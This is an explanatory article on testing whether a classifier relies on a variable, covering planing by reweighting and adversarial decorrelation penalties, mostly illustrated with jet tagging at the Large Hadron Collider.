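# Removing a variable from a classifier to find out whether the classifier relies on it

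## What it means for a classifier to rely on a variable

A classifier is a program that sorts examples into classes. Modern classifiers learn to do this from labelled data, without being told which features to use. A removal test is a way to find out afterwards which ones they used. The experimenter removes a variable from the classifier's training, output or internal representation, and treats the effect on performance or behaviour as evidence of whether the classifier relied on it. Particle physicists developed much of the method between 2013 and 2017. Researchers in fairness, text classification and medical imaging use closely related methods.

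A typical case comes from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, where proton collisions produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. Most jets start from a single quark or gluon. A few come from a W boson, a heavy particle that can decay into two quarks, and if the W moves fast enough, both quarks end up in the same jet. Physicists call the W jets signal and the ordinary jets background, and they call a classifier that tells them apart a tagger. *Jet-Images* (de Oliveira, Kagan and colleagues, 2015) trained neural networks for this task on eight million simulated jets. The networks received each jet as a 25-by-25 image in which each pixel recorded how much energy landed there. They outperformed the hand-built quantities that physicists had been using, whether those quantities were used alone or in pairs.

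Such a network may have learned little more than the jet's mass. A W boson weighs about 80 GeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass), so the masses of W jets cluster near that value, while those of background jets spread widely. Mass was not among the inputs, but the network could have computed it, to a good approximation, from the energies and positions of the pixels.

De Oliveira and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they combined the network's output with the mass, reasoning that this would not improve performance if the network had already learned all the useful information in the mass. Performance improved noticeably, so the networks had not fully learned the mass. Second, they weighted the jets so that mass, momentum and a measure of two-pronged shape had the same distribution in signal and background. The original network did much worse on the weighted jets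 but stayed well above chance, and a new network trained with the weights did better still, so the networks clearly used more than the mass. Neither test settles how much the original network's own computation depended on the mass, and explaining why requires a few definitions.

### Scores, proxies and independence

A classifier's score is the number it outputs for an example, with higher numbers indicating the positive class (here, W jets). The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an example is under the positive class than under the negative class. Any increasing function of this ratio is a best possible score.

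Suppose a hypothetical variable is high in 80% of positives and 20% of negatives. The likelihood ratio is 4 for a high value and 1/4 for a low one. If the variable itself is the score, a random positive scores higher than a random negative with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and ties with probability 0.32. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 0.80. No classifier that uses only this variable can have a higher AUC.

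The variable under test, written *m*, may be an input or, like the jet mass, a quantity computed from the inputs. Deleting an input column rarely removes the information in it, because other features, called proxies, carry some or all of the same information. Kasieczka and Shih (2020) warn in *DisCo Fever* that, for this reason, dropping mass from a tagger's inputs may not be enough. Experimenters therefore often impose a condition on the classifier's score instead of removing an input.

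The weakest such condition, zero linear correlation between the score and *m*, is too weak. Suppose *m* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the score is *m*². The correlation is zero, yet a score of 0 means that *m* is 0. Independence is stricter because it requires the score to have the same distribution at every value of *m*. *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer, 2016) writes this as p(s | m) = p(s | m′) for every score s and every pair of values m and m′. The paper also defines a version that holds within one class only, p(s | m, y) = p(s | m′, y), where y is the class label.

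The two versions can give very different results. Suppose we keep the invented variable *m* and add a second clue that is present in 90% of positives and 10% of negatives, whatever the value of *m*. A classifier that outputs 1 when the clue is present and 0 otherwise doesn't use *m*, and its score is independent of *m* within each class. But if the classes are equally large, 80% of the high-*m* examples are positives, so the classifier outputs 1 for 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of them, compared with 26% of the low-*m* examples. Over the whole data set, the score depends strongly on *m* because the classifier is accurate and *m* is correlated with the label. In W tagging, Kasieczka and Shih ask for independence on the background alone, as do Louppe and colleagues.

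### Three questions about "uses"

When someone asks whether a classifier "uses" a variable, they may be asking any of three things.

One question is whether the variable carries information about the label. The answer depends on the data, not on any trained classifier. Looking at the variable alone makes this easy to misjudge. De Oliveira and colleagues give the example of two fair coins that each come up +1 or −1, with a label equal to their product. Each coin is independent of the label on its own, even though the two together determine it.

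Another question is whether a classifier could do as well without the variable. That depends on what proxies exist and how well the learning method exploits them. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) addresses this question by considering all models whose expected loss is within a small margin of a reference model's. These models form the Rashomon set, named after a phenomenon that *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) describes as many different models explaining a data set equally well. One model in the set may depend heavily on the variable while another ignores it.

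The last question is whether this trained classifier depends on *m* in its own computation, which is what "reliance" means from here on. When *m* is an input, *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) measures reliance by holding the model fixed, replacing *m* with a new random draw, and recording the change in loss.

A variable can carry information about a classifier's output even if the classifier does not rely on it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. The model had an AUC of 0.772. It did not include body mass index, so changing body mass index alone cannot change its output, and a method that scores features by intervening on them gives body mass index zero importance. A method based on how the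 expected prediction changes when a person's body mass index is observed gives it substantial importance, because body mass index varies together with features that the model does include. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two approaches agree only when the features are mutually independent, which they seldom are.

Suppose a data set contains a variable *m* and an exact copy of it in another column. Classifier A computes its score from *m*, and classifier B from the copy. To test whether a classifier relies on *m*, an experimenter can delete the column *m* and retrain, or retrain with planing, which weights the training examples so that *m* has the same distribution in every class. The experimenter can also scramble the column *m* in the classifier's inputs without retraining.

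| AUC | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| As first trained | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After deleting *m* and retraining | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After planing *m* and retraining | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After scrambling *m*, no retraining | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Deleting the variable and retraining doesn't reduce performance, because the new classifier can use the copy instead. Planing eliminates the classifier's ability to separate the classes, because it equalises the copy along with the original. Both results are the same for A and B because retraining discards the original classifier, so A and B differ only in the last row.

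A retrained model shows whether a classifier could do as well without the variable, for the given learning method and the given way of removing it. *Competition analysis on the over-the-counter credit default swap market* (2020), which applies the idea to finance, uses the term "algorithm reliance" for refitting on different sets of features, and states that this compares several models and does not measure the reliance of any one. The two kinds of procedure are easy to confuse because both are called removal. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) tabulates existing explanation methods, some of which train separate models without the feature while others perturb an existing model.

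With an extra assumption, retraining can also measure the information in the data. Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, assume that a deep enough network with ample training comes close to the lowest possible error. The loss in performance after planing then measures the discriminating information removed with the variable. In one of their simulations, the AUC of a network separating a hypothetical heavy particle from background fell from 0.989 to 0.494, about chance level, when they planed the mass. If only mass separates the classes, the original network must have relied on the mass or on something equivalent to it. Most cases are less clear, and a partial drop does not support this conclusion.

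Jet mass is harder to test than the variables in the two-column example because there is no mass column to scramble. Changing a jet's mass requires changing its pixels, which also alters other properties of the jet. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, could predict jet mass almost perfectly from the internal layers of a tagger for top quarks (a linear fit explained about 97% of the variance). This doesn't establish that the tagger relies on mass, because a network's layers can contain information that doesn't affect its score.

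### Where the method came from

Physicists built these tools to keep taggers from distorting a measurement, not to find out what the taggers rely on. A new particle typically shows up as a bump in a mass spectrum, on top of a smooth background whose height physicists estimate from the regions on either side. If a tagger's score tracks the mass, the background jets it accepts are mostly those with the right mass, so they form a bump even when there is no new particle. Dolen, Harris and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Thinking outside the ROCs* with a single hand-built variable, the measure of two-pronged shape. They subtracted from this variable a fitted linear function of the logarithm of the squared mass (scaled by the jet's momentum). This flattened the background spectrum with no loss of separating power in the mass range they cared about.

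Learned classifiers had the same problem earlier. *uBoost* (2013) changed the training of boosted decision trees, which are classifiers made of many small trees, so that the share of accepted events would be uniform across chosen variables. In *New approaches for boosting to uniformity*, Rogozhnikov, Bukva and colleagues (2014) gave an example that resembles a removal test. They trained trees on simulated signal and on background from a neighbouring range of masses, a common practice when clean background is hard to get. Standard trees learned the difference in mass, an artefact of how the background sample was obtained. In the signal region, they let through about three times as much background as the training region suggested. Trees that had to treat all masses alike did not have this problem.

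The diagnostic use dates from the jet-image networks of 2015. Chang and colleagues credit the weighting procedure to that work and named it planing, after the woodworking technique for smoothing a surface. Meanwhile, Louppe and colleagues had introduced an adversary, a second network trained to predict the variable from the classifier's score while the classifier is trained to make it fail. Shimmin, Sadowski and colleagues (2017) applied this method to jet mass in *Decorrelated Jet Substructure Tagging using Adversarial Neural Networks*. Their conventional network separated signal from background better, but a physicist would accept the adversarially trained one because it gave a higher discovery significance when the background rate was uncertain by 50%. It reached 3.67 standard deviations, compared with 2.82 for the conventional network, which did best with no selection on its output.

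The practical need remains. The CMS Collaboration (2026), in *Particle transformers for identifying Lorentz-boosted Higgs bosons*, requires a score that is stable across jet masses. It trains the classifier on simulated Higgs-like particles with masses from 15 to 250 GeV, so that no single mass marks the signal. *Learning the Standard Model Manifold* (2026) applies both planing and the 2016 linear correction to a detector of unusual collisions.

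Researchers outside physics developed similar tools. Louppe and colleagues point out that fairness researchers face the same mathematical problem when they try to build a classifier whose output is independent of gender, colour or age. In text classification the variable may be a demographic trait of the writer, and in medical imaging it may be the hospital that took the scan. Most of these researchers, like those in physics, want a classifier whose output is independent of the variable. Successful decorrelation (training or transforming a classifier until its score is nearly independent of *m*) can achieve this without showing whether the earlier classifier relied on the variable.

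### The procedure in outline

A removal test that is meant to support a claim about reliance has six steps.

1. **Train a baseline.** Record its AUC and check that it is near the best attainable, for example by adding *m* to the inputs. For Chang and colleagues this raised the AUC only from 0.9885 to 0.9890. The jet-image networks, which improved when combined with the mass, would have failed this check.
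2. **Choose the variable.** Decide also whether the score should be independent of it over all examples or within one class.
3. **Remove it.** The experimenter can plane the training data, or add a penalty to the training objective that grows with the dependence between score and *m*.
4. **Check the removal.** Train a fresh probe, a new predictor of *m* that played no part in the removal, and see whether it can still recover the variable.
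5. **Compare.** Evaluate the baseline and the retrained classifier on the same data, over several training runs, since random starting weights alone shift the AUC. Chang and colleagues used ten networks for each figure.
6. **Confirm on the original classifier.** Change *m* in the baseline's inputs or internal representation, leave everything else about the baseline alone, and measure how far its score moves.

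## Removing a variable by reweighting the training data

Planing gives a variable the same distribution in both classes by changing how much each training example counts. The examples themselves and the design of the network stay the same.

Chang and colleagues compute the weights for a chosen variable, train a new network on the weighted data, and look for a large drop in AUC compared with the original network.

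### Computing the weights

To compute the weights, the experimenter counts the signal and background examples separately, using the same bins of *m* for both. Each example gets a weight inversely proportional to the number of examples of its own class in its bin. Kasieczka and Shih write this weight as A/n, where n is that number and A is a constant that sets the total weight of the class.

A hypothetical sample has 100 signal and 100 background examples, divided into two bins. To make both classes flat, the weights should bring each class's count to 50 in each bin.

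| | Signal, high *m* | Signal, low *m* | Background, high *m* | Background, low *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 80 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Weight | 0.625 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.833 |
| Weighted count | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Weighting lowers the AUC of a classifier that uses only *m* from 0.70 to 0.50. During training, the weights multiply each example's contribution to the loss, the quantity the network learns to minimise. The same mistake therefore adds four times as much to the loss on a low-*m* signal example as on a high-*m* one.

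Unequal weights reduce a sample's statistical precision. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², estimates how many equally weighted examples would give the same precision. For the signal, the weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to 156.25, so the effective size is 64. For the background, it is 96. *Exploring Theory Space with Monte Carlo Reweighting* (2014) expresses the same loss as the factor by which the statistical error of a reweighted histogram grows, √(1 + σ²/μ²), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the weights. This factor is 1.25 for the signal.

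Instead of making both classes flat, reweighting can give one class the shape of the other, as long as the two end up alike, as Bradshaw, Mishra and colleagues (2019) point out in *Mass Agnostic Jet Taggers*. *Interaction networks for the identification of boosted H→bb̄ decays* (2019), which trains a tagger for Higgs bosons that decay to bottom quarks, does not reweight the signal and multiplies each background jet by the ratio of signal to background counts in its mass bin. In the two-bin sample, this would give the background weights of 2 and 0.333. The effective sizes would be 100 for the signal and 60 for the background, so which class loses precision depends on the shape chosen.

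### What the new network learns

If the inputs x determine *m*, as the pixels of a jet image roughly determine its mass, the likelihood ratio is a product of two factors:

p_S(x) / p_B(x) = [p_S(m) / p_B(m)] × [p_S(x | m) / p_B(x | m)]

S stands for signal and B for background. The first factor is how much more common this value of *m* is in the signal than in the background. The second compares signal and background examples that have the same *m*.

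Planing divides the signal density by p_S(m) and the background density by p_B(m), then multiplies both by the same target shape u(m). The weighted densities are u(m) p_S(x | m) and u(m) p_B(x | m). Their ratio is p_S(x | m) / p_B(x | m), because u(m) cancels. With enough data and capacity, the output of a network trained on the weighted sample approaches an increasing function of this ratio. A flat target and a signal-shaped target therefore lead to the same ideal score, although the two reduce precision by different amounts.

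The choice of target shape affects the score when the inputs only partly determine *m*, as when *m* is the hospital that took a scan. The network then learns the ratio of two averages over all the values of *m* that could go with the input, ∫u(m) p_S(x | m) dm and ∫u(m) p_B(x | m) dm, and u(m) does not cancel.

Even in the clean case, planing does not guarantee that the score is independent of *m*, because *m* still appears in the second factor. Suppose the examples in the two-bin sample also carry a clue. At high *m*, the clue is present in 90% of the signal and 10% of the background. At low *m*, it is present in half of each, so it is useless. The ideal network trained on the planed sample learns a ratio of 9 for high-*m* examples with the clue, 1/9 for high-*m* examples without it, and 1 for all low-*m* examples. The score therefore determines *m* exactly, even though *m* has the same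 distribution in both classes. If the clue worked equally well at both values of *m*, the score would be independent of *m* within each class.

The example also shows why the choice of test data matters. The new network has an AUC of 0.80 on the planed data and 0.85 on the unweighted data. The ideal network for the unweighted data has likelihood ratios of 18 for high *m* with the clue, 1/3 for low *m*, and 2/9 for high *m* without the clue. It ranks the examples in the same order as the new network, so it has the same AUC on each data set. An experimenter who measured the ideal network on the unweighted data and the new network on the planed data would see a drop from 0.85 to 0.80, entirely because of the weights on the test examples.

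Chang and colleagues evaluate their retrained networks on planed test data, which suits their aim of finding out whether anything beyond the planed variable separates the classes. Kasieczka and Shih want a tagger for real collisions, where an event's class is unknown. Because the weights depend on the class, they set all the weights to one at test time.

### Planing until nothing is left

Chang and colleagues first tried the method on a toy problem with a known answer. Each example is a point with coordinates x, y and z. Background points fill the space evenly. Signal points are denser inside a circle in the x–y plane, and their density also changes linearly with z. A good classifier therefore needs both z and r, the distance from the centre of the circle.

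Each time, they trained a deep network and a linear network. The deep network had three hidden layers of 50 nodes. The linear network had no hidden layers, so it was an ordinary logistic regression and could only compute weighted sums of its inputs. It could not compute r, because r is not a weighted sum of x and y.

The deep network did better than the linear one on the raw coordinates. After Chang and colleagues planed r, both networks had an AUC of 0.610. These equal scores suggest that the remaining information is a linear function of the inputs, as z is here. When they planed both r and z, the deep network's AUC fell to 0.500.

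Chang and colleagues checked whether a network was close to the best possible by retraining it with an extra input, such as r, that it could in principle have computed from its existing inputs. They call this check saturation. If the network had already extracted the information, its AUC should hardly rise. In the toy problem, adding r raised the linear network to the level of the deep one, while the deep network gained almost nothing. They also used saturation to choose the depth of their networks, settling on three hidden layers because at that depth neither another layer nor an extra variable helped much.

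The next experiment used simulated physics data. The signal was a hypothetical particle called a Z′, with a mass of 1 TeV (1,000 GeV), that decays into an electron and a positron. The background was electron–positron pairs from a photon. The networks received each particle's energy and three momentum components. In one version, the Z′ has vector coupling, meaning that it interacts equally with left-handed and right-handed particles, as the photon does. In the other, it interacts only with left-handed particles, which changes the directions in which the electron and positron fly off.

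| AUC | Vector, linear | Vector, deep | Left-handed, linear | Left-handed, deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energies and momenta | 0.746 | 0.989 | 0.763 | 0.989 |
| Same inputs plus mass | 0.939 | 0.989 | 0.942 | 0.990 |
| Mass planed | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.627 | 0.626 |
| Mass and direction planed | not needed | not needed | 0.524 | 0.532 |

In the vector case, mass is the only real difference between signal and background, although the first two rows could easily be read otherwise. The linear network does much better once it has the mass, but it still falls short of the deep network because the Z′ signal is a peak in mass with background on both sides, and a linear network can only accept everything above or below some threshold. Histograms of the particles' directions also differ between signal and background, but after planing the mass they nearly coincide, and both networks are close to chance.

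The AUCs after planing differ slightly from chance. The linear network's AUC was 0.5055, and ten networks with different random starting weights varied by only 0.0003. The simulated classes differ only in the planed variable, so the excess over 0.5 cannot come from another physical difference. Chang and colleagues note that binning adds noise to the weights applied to the training data. All ten networks used the same data weights, so the spread between training runs omits this noise and understates the uncertainty in a planed AUC.

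In the left-handed case, planing the mass left an AUC of 0.626, and the linear network did as well as the deep one. This suggested that there was a second, roughly linear variable. Chang and colleagues saw in the planed histograms that the electron's rapidity, which measures how closely a particle's path follows the beam, was usually larger in magnitude than the positron's. They defined a new variable as the difference between the two magnitudes, and it had a correlation of 0.90 with the linear network's output. When they planed this variable together with the mass, the deep network's AUC fell to 0.532.

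That remainder could come from physics not captured by the two variables or from binning noise, which is worse in two dimensions because each bin holds fewer examples. Chang and colleagues suggest that planing the mass and both rapidities at once would help determine which it is.

Planing produces changes that are much easier to see than those from saturation. In the vector case, adding the mass as an input raised the deep network's AUC by 0.0005, while planing the mass lowered it by 0.49. With too few training runs, an experimenter could mistake the smaller change for zero. Planing also keeps the inputs the same, so the experimenter does not have to redesign the network for each comparison.

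However, someone has to think of the variables to plane. In the left-handed case, a physicist noticed the pattern in the histograms. Chang (2018), in *Learning Physics from Machine Learning*, lists this among the method's drawbacks and asks whether the search can be systematic or will always need physical intuition. When the AUC does reach 0.5, the planed variables are sufficient to explain the separation, but other sets of variables may be sufficient too.

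### Jet images, weighted and unweighted

Two years earlier, de Oliveira and colleagues had planed three variables together in their jet images, namely mass, momentum transverse to the beam, and τ21, a measure of two-pronged shape. They called this "uniform phase space". Their jets had masses of 65 to 95 GeV and transverse momenta of 250 to 300 GeV, and for this test they also required τ21 to be between 0.2 and 0.8.

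As intended, a classifier that combined mass and τ21 did no better than chance on the weighted jets. The network trained with the weights outperformed the original network on these jets, and De Oliveira and colleagues suggest this was because it did not need to learn τ21. Nachman, one of those researchers, concludes in the thesis *Investigating the Quantum Properties of Jets* (2016) that a significant fraction of the original network's "memory" goes to τ21 and mass.

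The two-factor formula gives another possible explanation for the gap between the two networks, without assuming limited memory. The original network's score depends on both factors. On the weighted jets, the first factor is unrelated to the class but still changes the score, which adds noise. Even an ideal network could lose performance this way, and retraining would restore it. The gap is therefore weak evidence about how the original network divides its capacity.

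De Oliveira and colleagues also looked for what the networks were using beyond the planed variables. They examined the jet pull angle, which describes how the radiation around one prong leans towards the other. This pattern differs between W jets and ordinary jets because the strong force connects their quarks and gluons differently. The pull angle accounted for a significant fraction of the remaining performance, but both networks outperformed it, and the one trained with the weights was clearly better.

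A weighted sample is artificial, since no collider produces jets in those proportions. De Oliveira and colleagues therefore repeated the test without the special weights, using only jets with masses of 79 to 81 GeV, transverse momenta of 250 to 255 GeV and τ21 between 0.19 and 0.21. These variables barely change within these ranges, so they can do little to separate the classes. Mass and τ21 were indeed little better than chance, and the original networks again did significantly better. So the additional information was present in ordinary jets and was not an artefact of the weights.

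The narrow window also has a weakness, because it tests the network at essentially one value of each variable. In the example with the clue, the network would separate the classes well without *m* in a window at high *m*, but could not separate them at all in a window at low *m*. Planing averages over the whole range. The two tests therefore complement each other, and it is reassuring that they agreed.

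### Bins, gaps and several variables

Every example of a class in the same bin gets the same weight, so planing doesn't remove differences between the classes within a bin. Suppose that inside one bin the background is flat while the signal density triples from one edge to the other. A network that can compute *m* precisely could still separate the classes within that bin with an AUC of 0.583. Halving the bin width roughly halves the excess over 0.5, but leaves fewer examples for estimating each weight. The bins need to be narrower than the sharpest feature in the data, which for the Z′ is a peak about 10 GeV wide in a range of 1,000 GeV. Bradshaw and colleagues found that binning effects were strongest near the ends of the mass range, and considered them easy to mitigate.

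A more serious problem arises when a bin contains only one class, such as background with no signal, because no weight can make the classes match there. A bin with very few examples of one class is almost as bad. If the signal counts in the two-bin sample were 99 and 1 instead of 80 and 20, the single low-*m* signal example would need a weight of 50, and the effective size of the signal sample would drop from 64 to about 4. The new network's behaviour at low *m* would then depend heavily on that one example.

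The usual remedy is to restrict the test to the range of *m* where both classes are reasonably common. The result then applies only to that range, so a classifier that relies on *m* mostly outside it, where *m* may separate the classes perfectly, could pass the test.

Planing several variables at once requires a bin for every combination of their values. With 20 bins per variable, two variables need 400 bins and three need 8,000. A million examples would leave an average of 125 in each of the 8,000 bins, and many bins would hold far fewer.

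Planing variables one at a time is no substitute for planing them jointly, because it does not equalise the distribution of their combinations across the classes. In the earlier example, the label is the product of two fair coins. Each coin already has the same distribution in both classes, so planing them separately changes nothing, and a network can still classify every example correctly. Planing them jointly is impossible because no combination of the two coins occurs in both classes.

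Rogozhnikov (2016), in *Reweighting with Boosted Decision Trees*, shows a related problem in real data. Rogozhnikov wanted to make simulated collisions resemble real ones, which requires the same kind of weights. He compared the two samples on eleven variables, measuring the mismatch in each by the largest gap between the cumulative distributions. Binned weights based on two of the variables reduced the mismatch in those two by about 96% but slightly increased it in seven of the other nine.

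Experimenters can avoid bins by training a classifier to produce the weights, a possibility that Chang and colleagues raised in 2017. In *Neural Networks for Full Phase-space Reweighting and Parameter Tuning*, Andreassen and Nachman (2019) do this by training a network to tell two samples apart. If the network's output for an example is f, a number between 0 and 1, then f/(1 − f) approximates the ratio of the two samples' densities at that point. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) notes that ratios of histograms do not extend beyond a few dimensions, while this method works in very high dimensions, including when the number of inputs varies from one example to the next.

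In the two-bin sample, 80 of the 120 high-*m* examples are signal, so an ideal weighting classifier outputs 2/3 for them, and f/(1 − f) is 2. For low *m* it outputs 1/4, so f/(1 − f) is 1/3. These are the same background weights we got from the histogram when we reweighted the background to match the signal's shape.

To use this for planing, the experimenter must give the weighting classifier only the variables to be removed. If it received all the inputs, its weights would remove every difference between signal and background, and the new network would perform at chance whatever the role of *m*. Andreassen and Nachman use all the inputs because they want one simulation to match another in every respect. *Reweighting simulated events using machine-learning techniques in the CMS experiment* (2024) describes the same use for top quarks at CMS, one of the large experiments at the Large Hadron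 Collider.

Learned weights do not solve the problem of missing examples. Andreassen and Nachman assume that both samples cover the same range, and they warn that large weights can greatly reduce the statistical power of the data. Learned weights also tend to be least accurate where they are largest. Rogozhnikov suggests this is because examples there are easy to classify, so they contribute little to the loss and have little influence on training.

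Rogozhnikov instead uses a series of small decision trees. Each tree divides the data into a few regions where the two samples differ most, then adjusts the weights in each region to bring the samples closer together. The next tree works on the differences that remain. This method left mismatches below 0.008 in all eleven variables, compared with up to 0.049 for an ordinary classifier.

Later users have been more cautious. *Boosted decision tree reweighting of simulated neutrino interactions* (2025) warns that decision trees easily fit random fluctuations in their training sample, and recommends limiting their depth or pruning branches. In *Studies on R_K with Large Dilepton Invariant-Mass* (2024), the trees performed only slightly better than a histogram, and their settings were hard to choose because there is no reliable way to measure the distance between two distributions in many dimensions.

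To make up for the lack of a distance measure, Rogozhnikov trains another classifier to tell the reweighted samples apart and evaluates it on examples not used to compute the weights. For planing, this classifier should receive only the planed variables. If its AUC on the weighted data is clearly above 0.5, the samples still differ in those variables, and the main network's AUC is not yet worth interpreting.

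### What planing does to the other inputs

Reweighting the training data for one variable also changes the distributions of the others. Bradshaw and colleagues trained networks to recognise two-pronged jets from a hypothetical particle with a mass of 200 GeV. The inputs were eleven measures of jet shape, which did not include mass. One kind of measure, τ1, is small when the jet's energy lies close to a single axis. Another, τ2, is small when the energy lies close to either of two axes, as it does in a two-pronged jet.

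Before Bradshaw and colleagues planed the mass, τ1 separated signal from background and τ2 hardly did. Afterward, the two classes looked much more alike in τ1 and less alike in τ2.

The change in τ1 came from its role as a proxy for mass. At a given momentum, a heavier jet spreads its energy more widely, which increases τ1. The change in τ2 probably came from two effects that had been cancelling. Signal jets have a low τ2 for their mass because they have two prongs, but they also tend to be heavy, which raises τ2.

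The two-bin sample can reproduce this cancellation. Suppose τ2 is large in 48 of the 80 high-mass signal jets and 4 of the 20 low-mass ones. In the background, suppose it is large in 32 of the 40 high-mass jets and 20 of the 60 low-mass ones. In total, τ2 is large in 52 of the 100 jets in each class, so it appears useless for telling them apart. With the planing weights, τ2 is large in 40% of the signal and 57% of the background.

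At any given mass, τ2 was just as informative before planing, and a good network that could estimate the mass from its other inputs could already have used that information. It just wasn't visible in the histogram of τ2 alone. An experimenter who drops inputs because they look uninformative individually may therefore discard the ones that the planed network needs.

In this experiment, the network trained on planed data had an AUC of 0.778 on unweighted test jets, compared with 0.872 for the ordinary network. When set to keep half the signal, it accepted nearly three times as much background as the ordinary network, but the mass spectrum of that background was much closer to the original. Some distortion remained. This is expected because planing equalises the mass distributions of the two classes but does not require the score to be independent of mass.

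## Removing a variable by penalising the classifier's output

Instead of reweighting the examples, an experimenter can make independence part of the training objective by adding a penalty:

L = L_class + λ D(s, m)

L_class is the ordinary classification loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. D measures how strongly the score s depends on the variable under test, and is zero when the two are independent. The penalty strength λ sets how much accuracy can be lost for a given reduction in dependence. When λ = 0, training is ordinary. If λ is very large, the total loss may be lowest when every example gets the same score, which is independent of every variable but useless for classification.

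*A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties* (Ghosh and Nachman, 2021) presents planing and the various penalties as special cases of one objective. Planing applies weights to the classification loss L_class and sets the penalty strength λ to zero, so it produces a single classifier, whereas a penalty leaves the weights unchanged and produces a different classifier for each λ.

Dependence can only be measured across a group of examples, so the software calculates D on a batch, the group of examples used for one update of the network's weights. Training requires the value of *m* for these examples, but the finished classifier can run without *m*.

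### What the adversary predicts

One way to measure dependence is to train an adversary to predict *m* from the score. If it predicts *m* better than is possible without the score, the score carries information about *m*. *Dealing with Nuisance Parameters using Machine Learning in High Energy Physics* (2020) credits Louppe and colleagues with first proposing this method as a way to make classifiers in particle physics robust to uncertainties.

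Their adversary outputs a probability distribution over *m*. Its loss, L_adv, is the average of −ln of the probability (or probability density) that it gave to the true value. The two networks share one objective:

min over the classifier, max over the adversary, of L_class − λ L_adv

The adversary affects only L_adv, which has a minus sign in the objective, so it maximises the objective by predicting *m* as well as possible. The classifier has to keep L_class low and L_adv high.

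Suppose, as in the earlier example, that *m* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the score is *m*². Without the score, an adversary does best by giving each value a probability of one third, for a loss of ln 3 = 1.10. If it is given a score of 0, *m* must be 0, so the loss is zero. If it is given a score of 1, −1 and 1 are equally likely, so the loss is ln 2 = 0.69. Two thirds of the examples have a score of 1, so the average loss falls to 0.46.

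The difference between 1.10 and 0.46 is the mutual information between the score and *m*, the amount by which knowing the score reduces uncertainty about *m*. Louppe and colleagues show that for the best possible adversary, L_adv equals the uncertainty about *m* that remains after the score is known. The adversarial penalty therefore equals the mutual information, apart from a constant that the classifier cannot change.

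This works only if the adversary predicts enough about *m*. An adversary that outputs a single value and is trained with squared error does best by predicting the average of *m* at each score. In the example, this average is 0 whether the score is 0 or 1, so the score doesn't improve the adversary's prediction, and the penalty misses the dependence, just as linear correlation does. Ghosh and Nachman use a squared-error adversary for a continuous setting of a physics simulation. This adversary can detect that the average setting changes with the score, but not that the spread does.

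An adversary that predicts which of several bins *m* falls in would detect the dependence in the example, but it does not distinguish between values within a bin. Louppe and colleagues avoid bins by building the predicted distribution of *m* from five bell curves. The adversary's 15 outputs set the centre, width and weight of each curve. Kasieczka and Shih use 20 curves for jet mass.

### Training two networks against each other

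Louppe and colleagues alternate between updating the adversary several times with the classifier fixed and updating the classifier once with the adversary fixed. In a toy problem where the position of the signal depended on *m*, the classifier's accuracy first fell as its score revealed less about *m*, then began to recover.

If some classifier is both as accurate as possible and independent of *m*, the solution of the objective provably has both properties. Often no such classifier exists, because *m* helps determine the best decision, and λ then sets the trade-off between accuracy and independence. The proof also assumes that both networks are flexible enough, and it does not guarantee that alternating updates will reach the solution.

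A gradient reversal layer lets the experimenter train both networks in one pass. The gradient is the set of numbers that shows which way to move each weight to lower the loss, and the software computes it by working backwards from the output. Ghosh and Nachman place the layer between the classifier and the adversary. The layer passes the score forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a negative constant on the way back. The adversary's weights therefore move to lower L_adv, while the penalty pushes the classifier's weights in the direction that raises it.

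This kind of training can fail badly, because it can reward the classifier more for reversing the relationship between its score and *m* than for removing it. Suppose *m* has two equally common values, and the adversary has learned that a high score means a high *m* with probability 0.99. If the classifier made its score independent of *m*, the loss of a fully adapted adversary would rise to ln 2 = 0.69. If the classifier instead reversed the pattern, so that high scores went with low *m*, the adversary's loss would jump to −ln 0.01 = 4.6 until it adapted, even though the score would reveal *m* as clearly as before.

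This reward has no upper limit, because −ln p grows without bound as p approaches zero. Kasieczka and Shih warn that training can therefore quickly diverge to a meaningless result. The usual defence is to train the adversary faster than the classifier, so that the adversary's predictions are never far out of date. Hawthorne-Gonzalvez and Sevior (2017), in *The use of adversaries for optimal neural network training*, updated the adversary 100 times for every update of the classifier. Their data came from Belle, an experiment that studied the decays of particles called B mesons. The learning rates in the table set how far the weights move at each update.

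| | Adversary predicts | Extra training for the adversary | Learning rate, classifier | Learning rate, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shimmin and colleagues | One of ten mass bins | 100 updates before joint training | 0.001 | 1 |
| Hawthorne-Gonzalvez and Sevior | Five bell curves | 100 updates before each classifier update | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| Kasieczka and Shih | 20 bell curves | 20 passes through the data before joint training | 0.000003 | 0.0001 |

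The last row gives the initial rates for joint training of a network that uses hand-built jet variables. Before that stage, Kasieczka and Shih trained the classifier alone for 200 passes through the data. They had to tune all these settings by hand, and by their count, using an adversary more than doubles the number of settings.

### Applying the method to jet mass

When Shimmin and colleagues applied the method to jet mass, their signal was a hypothetical particle with a mass of 100 GeV that decays into two quarks inside a single jet. The classifier had eleven inputs, including the jet mass itself. The adversary predicted which of ten mass bins a jet belonged to. Each bin held a tenth of the background jets, so an adversary with no useful information would have a loss of ln 10 = 2.30. Signal jets had zero weight in the adversary's loss, so the penalty applied only to dependence on mass among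 background jets. A λ of 100 gave a good compromise.

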